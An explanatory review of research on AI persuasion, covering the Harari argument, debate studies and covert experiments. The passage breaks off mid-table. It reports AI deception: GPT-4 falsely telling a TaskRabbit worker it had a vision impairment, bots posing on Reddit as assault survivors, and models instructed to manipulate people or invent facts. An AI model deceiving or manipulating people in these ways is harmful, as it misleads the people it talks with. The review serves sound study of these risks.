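# Can AI out-persuade humans in open debate? The evidence from single and repeated conversations

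## The argument that people cannot win a debate with a machine

Conversational AI is software that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. Most of it runs on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce more text. These models can argue as readily as they can translate or write code. Given a position to defend on rent control or immigration, a model will offer reasons, reply to objections and continue for as long as the other party does. Researchers call the study of this ability AI persuasion. Persuasion means changing what someone believes, favours or does by communicating with them. The persuader is the human or AI trying to cause the change, and the listener is the person whose views or behaviour the researchers measure.

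*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), hereafter "the expert study", reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. It found AI more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in private text conversations. This result could lead readers to the much broader conclusion that people will lose public debate to machines altogether, which others had argued before the study.

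### Harari's version

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the argument its best-known form. In *The Economist* in April 2023, he wrote that it is "utterly pointless" to spend time trying to change the declared opinions of a bot, a program that posts and replies automatically, while the bot "could hone its messages so precisely" that it might well influence us. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the passage. *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (Harari, 2024), a New York Times essay adapted from his book *Nexus*, argues that people who debate politics with a bot posing as a human lose twice, because they waste effort on a propaganda bot that is not open to persuasion and because each reply discloses something about them, which helps the bot to "hone its arguments and sway our views".

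Harari bases this argument on a view of democracy as a conversation, which became possible among millions of people only with the newspaper, the telegraph and the radio. He expects any big change in the technology of conversation to unsettle the politics built on it. He thinks chatbots will compete for intimacy, where social media algorithms competed for attention, and that a friend can sway our opinions in a way that mass media cannot.

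An earlier version of this worry dates from before chatbots could sustain a discussion. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Security Risks of Chatbots* (2018) asked why anyone would still take part in a discussion if "a thousand digital adversaries" tore apart each post almost as soon as it appeared. In this scenario, people lose because they leave the discussion, not because anyone is persuaded.

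Harari's own evidence consists of single cases. While OpenAI was developing GPT-4, testers had the model ask a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle of distorted letters that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious, and lost his job after going public. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, after a chatbot on the Replika app had encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. These cases show that a chatbot can deceive people and gain a strong emotional hold on them. But nobody in them changes a political opinion during a debate, and there is no human persuader to compare the chatbot with. Harari also grants that Chail apparently had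 mental difficulties beforehand and came up with the assassination plan on his own.

The claim that the bot will not change its position is the easier part of this argument to accept. *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024) describes a demonstration, using the models of that time, in which bots had instructions to discuss five falsehoods about a ballot measure called Proposition 86. They essentially refused to talk about anything else, yet they coped well with objections. When a human participant pointed out that the measure required age verification and said nothing explicit about data collection, the bot could take up the new line of reasoning, but it never changed sides. That stubbornness came from a prompt that people wrote. A party spokesman with a briefing note does not give way either, and citizens have long argued with spokesmen. The difference with software is that running the bot for an hour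 costs its owner almost nothing, while the human still has to spend an hour arguing with it.

So wasted effort is only a nuisance, and the argument depends mainly on the other loss, a change in the human's own views.

### Five premises

The argument for that other loss, and for extending it from one person to a whole public, contains at least five empirical claims. Researchers can test each one separately, and any of them could be false even if the others are true.

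1. In a single conversation, an AI persuades people better than a human persuader would. An experimenter can assign listeners at random to one or the other and compare.
2. The AI learns from its conversations and so becomes more persuasive. Here the comparison is between a persuader that has the information and one that lacks it.
3. People come to trust the AI, and the trust makes them easier to persuade. To find out, researchers have to follow the same people over weeks or months.
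4. The changes of mind last, or small ones add up. Someone has to go back and ask again.
5. The AI can draw enough people into conversation to dominate public debate. An experiment that pays its participants cannot settle this, because the payment is what brings the listeners in.

Harari asserts most of these outright. His point about intimacy concerns trust, and his point that chatbots can "mass-produce" intimate relationships with millions of people concerns reach. He seems to assume that the changes last.

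The argument depends on some of its five premises more than others. If AI systems learned nothing from their conversations, or if people never trusted them, the argument would be weaker but could still hold. Skill and reach matter more because their effects multiply. The shift in a population's average opinion is roughly the share of people the persuader reaches, times the average shift per person reached, times the fraction of that shift that remains on the day that matters.

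Take an invented country of ten million adults. An AI moves each listener by 11 points on a 100-point scale and gets 50,000 people to talk to it, which is half of one per cent. Across the country, average opinion moves by 0.055 points. A human campaign with half the skill, 5.5 points per listener, reaches 500,000 people and moves the average by 0.275 points, five times as much. The AI wins every one-to-one comparison and loses the country. (The sum is crude. It leaves out people who pass an argument on to friends, and it assumes that those who agree to talk are as movable as everyone else.)

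Because an AI's total influence is its persuasive skill multiplied by its reach, an AI no better than an average human persuader, or even slightly worse, could still dominate if it reached enough people. The argument's conclusion therefore requires some skill and some reach, but not superhuman skill, which would only reduce the reach needed.

Readers of the Econlib piece debated this in the comments in May 2023. MarkW wrote that "Attention is scarce, not text", and asked how a bot would ever get into a conversation with him, since he does not answer calls from unknown numbers. Dylan pointed to "wrong number" text scams, whose operators chat with a stranger for weeks or months before asking for money, so enough people evidently do answer. These are only two commenters' opinions, but the disagreement has hardly changed since. Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher on the social effects of AI, sides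 with MarkW in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, arguing that persuasiveness is the "easy" part and getting someone's attention is the hard part. Hackenburg and colleagues also list reach among the barriers that might slow or stop the effects they measured.

### What "the more we talk" can mean

Harari says that the more we talk with the bot, the more we disclose. That description can cover three different mechanisms.

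A long conversation has many turns, each made up of one message from the listener and the persuader's reply. By the fifth turn, the model can draw on four earlier turns and drop an argument that didn't work. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, argue that generative AI carries a new kind of risk partly because it can adjust its strategy to the listener's input in real time, which a leaflet or television advertisement cannot do.

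A person can also return to the same AI over days, weeks or months, which is repeated conversation in the proper sense. This gives trust time to grow, and if the system keeps a memory of the person, it can use in June what they told it in March. El-Sayed and colleagues worry that people may be persuaded in small steps that they sometimes fail to notice. Harari's extreme case is Chail, who exchanged 5,280 messages with his chatbot.

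Or the AI can talk with many different people, perhaps only once each. Knowledge about listeners in general could then build up, so that an argument that worked on one person can be used on the next. Harari's precedent is the social media algorithm that learned, by experimenting on millions of users, that greed, hate and fear keep people looking at a screen. But a language model doesn't improve just by having a million conversations. Somebody has to record how they ended and use the record to train or instruct the model.

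Evidence about one of these is of little use for judging the others. In Study 1 of the expert study, the median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Many listeners took part in several sessions, but the researchers assigned partners at random and measured each conversation separately, so the figures could not reflect any acquaintance between one person and one AI. A finding that AI does well over six turns is compatible with people growing fonder of it, or tiring of it, by the sixtieth conversation.

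### Opponents and onlookers

In everyday speech, winning a debate can mean that the opponent gives in, but more often it means that the people watching think you argued better. Only the second counts as winning in competitive debating and in many experiments where AI systems debate each other. In one set-up from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), two debaters receive opposite statements and argue for three rounds before a judge picks the winner. Their instructions forbid them to concede, so a debater wins by convincing the judge rather than the opponent.

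This weakens the "lose twice" argument when other people are reading. A reply to a propaganda bot under a news article may persuade other readers, even though it won't persuade the bot. What the bot learns about its opponent is also less useful there, because those readers have different weak spots. They also see both sides, whereas in a private conversation with a persuasive AI, only the listener can make the opposing case, and they may never have thought about the subject before.

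Private conversations matter in their own right, because hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, some of them about politics. But private conversation differs from open debate, and a persuader who excels in one may not excel in the other.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Harari uses the word "manipulate" for what bots do, while most experimenters use "persuade". The terms overlap, and sources define them differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. Simon distinguishes the two by whether people are given reasons they can inspect and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind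 study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, and deception as a special case of manipulation.

People disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes tactics such as gaslighting, which makes a person doubt their own judgement, and guilt trips, but also continual nagging, which everyone notices, and the open threat to sulk. It seems better to define manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, whether or not they can see it happening. The TaskRabbit episode counts as manipulation on any of these definitions. A chatbot that gives accurate figures on the cost of a policy and invites questions is using rational persuasion, even if its owner has a stake in the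 answer.

Many real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. They add that rational persuasion can also do harm. For example, someone may be persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

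Measuring a change of mind does not show how it came about. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure the means and the result separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. Others talked with the same model when it had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the conversations and recorded what participants believed and did afterwards. How often the model used these cues did not consistently predict how far it succeeded. Researchers therefore need to examine the transcripts, not just the size of the effect, to learn whether an AI manipulates people.

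Whether AI or people are ahead can depend on how persuasion is defined. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion very broadly, to include seizing people's attention, building relationships and swaying masses of people as well as arguing in dialogue. By that standard, Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional, although it beats professionals in the laboratory. On the narrower definition, where persuasion begins once two parties are talking, the laboratory result stands and the ability to reach people is a separate question.

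### How researchers measure a change of mind

In the usual method, listeners rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation and again afterwards. Researchers randomly assign each listener either to a persuader or to a control group.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the statement is "The government should make bus travel free." Listeners who talk with a persuasive AI start at an average of 40 and finish at 52. A second group also starts at 40, has an equally friendly chat with an AI about gardening, and finishes at 41. The persuasive group moved by 12 points, but 1 of those points would apparently have come anyway, from answering the same question twice or from spending 15 minutes with a chatbot. The persuasive effect is therefore 12 minus 1, or 11 percentage points. Researchers call the gardening chat an active control, because the comparison group does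 everything the other group does except hear the case for free buses. In the expert study, the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic.

The size of the measured effect depends on the control group. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group had no conversation and instead read information cards that favoured one side, just as the AI did. The study therefore measured what conversation adds to one-sided reading. That effect would normally be smaller than the effect of the same conversation measured against a chat about gardening. Results from two studies cannot be compared without checking which control each one used.

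The 11 points are an average shift in agreement, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Every listener might have moved by 11 points, or one in five might have moved by 55 while the rest did not move at all. The average also does not show how many people crossed from opposition to support. A listener could move 11 points and still be on the same side, whether in support (from 80 to 91) or firmly against (from 10 to 21).

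Listeners may also report what they think the researchers hope to hear. Comparing them with a control group that had a neutral chat does not fully remove this problem, because the control group heard no argument to be polite about. Hackenburg and colleagues answer that a shift still detectable months later is hard to explain as politeness or inattention. That seems right for the part of the shift that lasted, but most of the effect had gone by their follow-up.

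Changing someone's vote is harder still than winning their agreement. Someone who warms to free buses may vote for the same party as before because other issues matter more to them, or may not vote at all. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, and in which conversations packed with information, which shift attitudes most, did less to move people to real political action. Some researchers therefore now measure actions directly. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants for a commitment in principle and then for a commitment of money. In the expert study's last experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked with an AI gave more than those who had talked with a professional canvasser. Linch objects that a choice about fractions of a pound may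 not carry over to the donations people make in ordinary life.

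## Debates judged by an audience and arguments in public forums

Organizers usually score a public debate by polling the audience before and after the speeches. In Intelligence Squared, an American series of live debates, people vote for, against or undecided each time. The side whose share of the vote grows more wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016), a study of the series' transcripts, found that in 30% of debates the two sides' gains differed by less than 10%. Because results between good human debaters are often that close, a single debate is weak evidence about who is better.

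### Project Debater

IBM used the same rule for Project Debater, a system its researchers began building in 2012, long before language models could write a decent speech. According to *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021), each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a closing statement of up to two.

The system built its speeches mostly from sentences other people had written. Before any debate, it had split about 400 million newspaper articles into sentences and indexed them. When given a motion, it searched for sentences that made claims or offered evidence about the motion, ranked them, and classified each as for or against. It also drew on a collection of arguments that people had written or edited because they recur across debates. For example, in any debate about banning something, one side can warn of a black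 market. The system then removed repetitions, grouped the remaining arguments by similarity, gave each group a theme such as poverty, and fitted everything into a template.

To rebut its opponent, the system listed claims the opponent might make and prepared a reply to each. It then used speech recognition to transcribe the opponent's speech and checked which of the listed claims had come up. If the opponent said something that wasn't on the list, the system could offer little beyond stock responses to words such as "harmful".

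In February 2019 Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities debating championship, and lost the audience vote. But 79% of the audience already agreed with its side before the debate and only 13% disagreed, so it could win over at most 21%, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. In 2018 Project Debater had won one debate and almost tied another, according to two Scientific American articles, *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* and a news report on the system.

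Slonim and colleagues also ran a larger test without live audiences, using opening speeches on 78 motions. Fifteen people read each speech without knowing who or what had produced it, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech. Project Debater clearly beat the other automatic systems, including one built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. It came close to the human experts but scored significantly lower.

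A further test covered rebuttal. Raters read the system's opening speech, a human expert's opposing speech and the system's second speech. On 50 of the 78 motions, they gave the system's performance an average of at least 4 out of 5 for being "decent". They did not rate a human doing the same job, so the test cannot show how far behind the system was. The system also made some mistakes that no experienced debater would make, such as bringing in arguments about livestock on a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination.

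The paper on Project Debater concluded that debate was territory "where humans still prevail". That was a fair conclusion about a system that searched for sentences and arranged them. A large language model writes its own sentences and can respond to an argument that nobody predicted, so Project Debater's limits no longer apply.

### Experienced debaters against Llama

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of a language model in this kind of debate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. They chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

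The model won 51.2% of the time. There were 100 debates with five raters each, so the figure presumably counts individual verdicts, 256 out of 500. If all 500 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. Verdicts on the same debate are not independent, which makes the margin wider, so the result is a tie. The model ranked 6th of the 21 debaters by average score, though each human's average came from only about five debates.

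The raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. They scored the two equally on most measures of substance, such as evidence, originality and how convincing the case was. This is a little surprising, because a fluent and confident speaker might be expected to seem more convincing. Despite its better presentation, the model did not clearly win more often against serious debaters.

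Belluzzo and colleagues also asked the raters for their own opinions before and after the debate. These tended to move towards whichever side the rater had named as the winner, human or AI. The correlation does not show whether the better debater changed raters' minds or whether raters who had come round to one side for other reasons then named it the winner.

The study used Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, nearly two years before the researchers presented their results in May 2026. Hackenburg and colleagues found that newer models beat elite debaters in private text chats, so a current model would probably do better than a tie in the Oxford format too. It is hard to guess how much better, because a skilled opponent in a debate can answer each argument.

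Debating skill may also have a limited effect on an audience. In *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025), two AI systems debated each other, and three people voted before and after each debate. The system with the better planning method shifted votes its way more often. But when both sides argued reasonably well, the voters' own beliefs about the motion influenced their votes more than the debaters' strategy did.

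### What listeners do when they know

The raters in the Oxford-style study did not know which debater was the AI, but the audience at a real public debate might. A small experiment suggests that this knowledge matters. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 38 debates between amateurs and AI systems of the GPT-4 generation, plus 13 between two AIs. They turned the transcripts into audio with similar male voices for both sides and played the recordings to 15 people.

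Five of the listeners did not know that AI was involved, and they reported a change in their position 62% of the time. Another five knew that at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and the last five knew which speakers were AIs. Both of those groups reported a change about 34% of the time. Listeners who knew or suspected they were hearing an AI were also more critical of its arguments.

Each group had five people, so one unusually open-minded listener could change these percentages a good deal. The measure is also loose because it counts any reported change, whichever speaker caused it. Agreement ratings did not change from before to after the debates in the two informed groups, and they changed only slightly in most debates in the uninformed group.

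In the same study, only about 7% of the people who debated the AI said they had changed their minds, compared with nearly half of the listeners in an average debate. The debaters had chosen their subjects, preferably ones on which they held strong opinions, so they were harder to move from the start. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that a public argument mostly influences onlookers.

### DeepDebater and its AI judge

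In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) make a much bolder claim. Their system, DeepDebater, takes part in American policy debate, a school and college contest in which one team proposes a detailed plan and the other attacks it. Debaters read out "cards", quotations from published sources, each with a citation and a one-line summary of what it is meant to prove. DeepDebater draws on more than 3 million cards from real tournaments.

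The system divides the work among many AI agents, all running on GPT-4.1 mini. Within each group, agents write queries, search the cards, draft an argument and criticise the draft, until a reviewing agent approves it or the group reaches a set number of attempts. The groups work in sequence:

1. The first groups write the plan and find evidence that a problem exists, that nobody is solving it and that the plan would solve it. Others add advantages, each with a chain of evidence leading from the plan to some benefit.
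2. The opposing groups read that case and prepare several attacks. They may argue that the plan falls outside the motion, that it would cause a new disaster, that a different plan would be better, or that its philosophical assumptions are wrong. They also look for evidence against individual cards.
3. For each later speech, the agents receive the whole transcript so far and answer the arguments in it. Two agents act out the cross-examinations.
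4. A judging agent reads the complete transcript, picks a winner and explains the decision.

Other software can then read the speeches aloud through animated faces, and a person may take over any speech.

Roush and colleagues asked five coaches, each with over ten years' experience, to compare three advantages written by DeepDebater with three written by people, without telling them which were which. The coaches rated the system's work 4.32 out of 5 for quality and the human work 3.65. They also rated the system's summaries as more faithful to the quoted evidence, at 4.81 against 4.05. This is fairly good evidence that the system prepares good material, though the sample was tiny.

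The evidence that DeepDebater wins debates is much weaker. In 20 simulated rounds, ten on each side of the motion, it faced an opening case that people had written. The paper doesn't describe any human answering its rebuttals. Google's Gemini model judged every round and gave DeepDebater 17 wins out of 20, or 85%.

To check the judge, the researchers gave the same transcripts to two more AI models. The win rate was 80% with Claude as judge and 83% with GPT-4.1, but twenty rounds that each end in a win or a loss cannot produce 83%, and the paper does not explain the figure. The three models mostly agreed, but this helps only if they do not share the same biases, and there is good reason to think they do. When de Wynter and Yuan had four AI models judge their debates, the models picked the AI debater as the winner 62% of the time on average. Human annotators picked it 37% of the time, picked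 the other debater 39% of the time, and called the rest a draw, which the AI judges almost never did.

Comparing transcripts can also put human speakers at a disadvantage. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) tested an earlier system, Agent4Debate, in 30 debates against people, with both an AI judge and human judges. Software transcribed what the human debaters said, and the transcripts included verbal tics and recognition errors. The AI judge gave the humans their lowest marks for language. An audience in the room would hardly have noticed most of those faults.

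DeepDebater might be an excellent policy debater. Its makers could test this by entering it in rounds against good human teams, with experienced human judges. The software already lets people take the opposing side.

### Live debate in 2026

A search found no 2026 test in which a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, debated people aloud before a voting audience. The most similar event took place in Beijing on 18 October. The Beijing Daily report *北京怀柔科学城上演特殊辩论赛 4名博士生带“AI队友”打辩论* (北京日报, 2026) describes two teams, each with two doctoral students and two AI agents, debating whether people still need to learn programming. The agents composed their speeches on the spot. The judges favoured the team arguing that people no longer need to learn programming, the audience favoured the other team, and the organisers called it a draw.

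Both teams combined people and AI, so the vote could not show which debates better. Bu Dongbo, a co-chair of the conference that hosted the debate, said the organisers had mixed the teams on purpose to study how people and AI work together. Sun Yunhai, the student whom the judges named best debater, said the agents had improved noticeably in language and logic but that humans were still better at planning tactics. Sun also found it hard to predict what an AI teammate would say next.

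A more direct contest followed in Jiaxing on 25 November. 中华网's *人机交锋激荡青年思想火花 嘉兴市青年理论辩论赛决赛举行* (2026), an article on the portal China.com, describes an exhibition match between a debater, Meng Na, and an AI robot on whether strict discipline or encouragement is better for young officials. It praises the robot's tight logic and Meng's use of real cases and emotional appeal, but reports no vote or result.

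In a spoken debate, an AI cannot present a long, well-organised message to the audience all at once, and a human speaker has a face, a voice and a reputation. Nobody has measured how much these differences matter against a current model, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Most public argument happens in comment threads, without a moderator or a vote. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI in such threads without telling anyone taking part.

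The Reddit forum r/changemyview has nearly 4 million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta", which the forum records. Researchers can use these records to count successful arguments.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract that the Zurich team wrote while the experiment was still running, explains the method. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their software looked for new posts that a model could answer without knowing recent news. It assigned each post at random to one of three conditions:

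- In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post.
- In the personalised condition, it also received the writer's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Another model had guessed these from the writer's last 100 posts and comments.
- In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

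The first two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The software wrote 16 replies to each post, and an AI judge compared them in pairs, eliminating the weaker reply each time, until one was left. An account posing as an ordinary user posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. The team said a researcher had checked each comment for harmful or unethical content.

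The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The analysis kept only 478 of these, because the writers had deleted the rest.

| Condition | Replies that earned a delta | Percentile among all regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | – | – |

The percentiles compare the AI's success rate with those of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The experts were users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. Personal information made almost no difference, since the gap between 18.0% and 16.8% is well within the margin of error. Training on successful comments seems, if anything, to have lowered the success rate, although that condition used one model and the others used three.

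These effects are large and in one way more convincing than laboratory results, because the readers weren't paid to read the replies. But some of the gap has little to do with skill at arguing. Each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts, while the human baseline includes every quick remark made directly under a post. The comparison with experts only partly corrects for this, because experts also seldom write 16 drafts.

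A worse problem is that the accounts used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that they had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who awards a delta to a survivor's testimony may be responding to the supposed experience more than to the reasoning. The published results therefore do not separate the effect of argument from that of manipulation. It is also hard to see how these comments passed a check for unethical content.

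The experiment also does not show who wins in front of an audience, because deltas in this design came from the person on the other side of the argument. The closest measure of onlookers' opinions is karma, the points Reddit gives for comments that other users like. The accounts collected more than 10,000 points. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments in total, or roughly six points per comment, but the abstract gives no human figure for comparison.

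The team also wrote in the abstract that no user had ever raised the suspicion that the comments came from AI, and took this as a sign of how easily automated accounts could blend into a community. Reddit's automatic spam filters, however, eventually hid 21 of the team's 34 accounts. The experiment can't show what covert accounts like these could do to politics.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after running it. In April 2025 the moderators told the forum's users about the "unauthorized experiment". Users had not agreed to take part, to have software guess their ethnicity and politics, or to confide in invented victims. Reddit called the work "improper and highly unethical", as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

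The university's ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university at first stood by that approval, though the principal investigator received a warning. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, then said the company was considering legal action. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university said the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had conducted the research. The numbers above therefore come from a preliminary draft, and other researchers have not been able to examine its full data.

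### OpenAI's test on the same kind of argument

The moderators pointed out that research on their forum did not require any of this, and gave OpenAI as an example. OpenAI used an offline archive of the discussions, had models write replies to the posts, and hired contractors to rate them alongside human replies. According to Linch, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. Linch contrasts this with the 98th percentile in Zurich's live version and suspects that typical experiments fail to bring out all of a model's persuasive ability.

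That may be so, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's test ranked the quality of written arguments, while the Zurich team ranked success rates across whole accounts. Someone whose comments are reliably better than three-quarters of the rest could easily be among the top few per cent of users, because most users are inconsistent. The Zurich team also picked the best of 16 drafts and allowed, or failed to prevent, invented life stories. These differences could account for much of the gap even if the model has no hidden ability.

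OpenAI's contractors also judged an argument between other people, as the audience of a public debate does. The 78th percentile therefore probably better predicts what such an audience would think of GPT-4o, although the contractors rated the quality of the arguments and did not report whether their own opinions had changed.

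## AI against human persuaders in one-to-one conversation

A private conversation is easier to study than a public debate because the listener is the whole audience. Early comparisons, many of which used single written messages, found AI about as persuasive as ordinary people. Later ones found it more persuasive, and the expert study found that it also outperformed debating champions and people who persuade for a living.

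### When AI was about as persuasive as people

In April 2024 Anthropic published a test of short written arguments. It chose 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side of every topic. Three people defended each claim in about 250 words, knowing that the most persuasive writer would earn a bonus. Several of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments of the same length. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated their support again. In all, 3,832 people took part.

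The human arguments changed readers' views the most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, was so small that it could have been due to chance. Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before.

The comparison was a little unfair to both sides, because the human writers were not experts in persuasion and the models' scores were averages over four prompts. Each model's best prompt must have done better than the model's published score. Across the models, the most effective prompt allowed them to make up facts and sources.

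Anthropic also showed readers arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their views hardly changed. Careless answering is therefore an unlikely explanation for the other results. The test is less useful for ruling out politeness, because few people would pretend to doubt such a fact to please a researcher.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel), published in December 2025, also found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. It converted the results of separate experiments to one scale and pooled them. Seven studies met its criteria, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The scale was Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A *g* of 0 means no difference, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The pooled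 result was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a margin of error from –0.05 to 0.09.

But the 12 results varied far more than chance alone would explain. About 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Seven of the comparisons used a single written message, not a conversation. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025. The newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

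In Hölbling and colleagues' analysis, the model, format and subject together accounted for most of the disagreement, and conversations came out well ahead of single messages. However, the analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and they warn that the fit may be too good to trust. One of those estimates implies that the GPT-3 family was more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, other things being equal, which is hard to believe.

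"No difference on average" is a fair summary of the evidence up to early 2025, but much of that evidence comes from older models writing leaflet-style text. Two of the seven studies compared AI with people in live conversation, and AI was more persuasive in both.

### GPT-4 and the 64.4% figure

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the much-quoted statistic that GPT-4 was more persuasive than people 64.4% of the time. The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States between December 2023 and April 2024. Each person debated an anonymous opponent in writing for about ten minutes, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Software assigned the topic and each person's side.

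The experiment varied three things at once:

- The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4.
- The opponent either did or did not see six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.
- The topic came from a group on which people tend to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions.

This gives 12 conditions (2 × 2 × 3), with 50 debates in each. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

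GPT-4 with personal data did best. Participants who debated it had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than participants who debated a human without such data. This means that if we compare one participant from each group, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent 64.4% of the time. If GPT-4 and the humans were equally persuasive, the odds would be 1 to 1. Odds 81.2% higher are 1.812 to 1, so GPT-4 is ahead in 1.812 of every 2.812 comparisons, or 64.4%.

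The 64.4% figure leaves out ties, which are likely to be common on a five-point scale. If 40 of every 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would win about 39 and the human about 21, and the 64.4% would apply only to the 60 with a winner. The estimate is also rough, since the margin of error on the odds runs from 26.0% to 160.7% higher, which means GPT-4 would win between 56% and 72% of the comparisons that had a winner. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 of a point on the five-point scale.

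In all the other conditions, participants tended to finish further from their opponent's view than they had started. They had just spent ten minutes defending a side that software had chosen for them, and Salvi and colleagues point to earlier findings that people's opinions harden when they express them. Opponents in this experiment therefore had to overcome any effect of participants persuading themselves. People who ask a chatbot about a topic such as rent control usually haven't been told to defend a side.

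Without personal data, GPT-4's odds of persuading someone were 21.9% higher than a human's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment could still have missed a substantial lead for GPT-4, because the margin of error ran from 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher.

The experiment cannot show that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The original article concluded that it did, based on a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in that comparison. If the data had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, not 4%, and the usual cut-off is 5%. GPT-4 with personal data still beat the human baseline.

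### A quiz with money on both sides

Participants in that study earned the same fee however persuasive they were, so some may not have tried very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by paying persuaders for results. They also measured a more concrete outcome than opinion.

In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others could chat during each question with a partner, either one of 354 human persuaders or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner had instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that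 their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

| Partner argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
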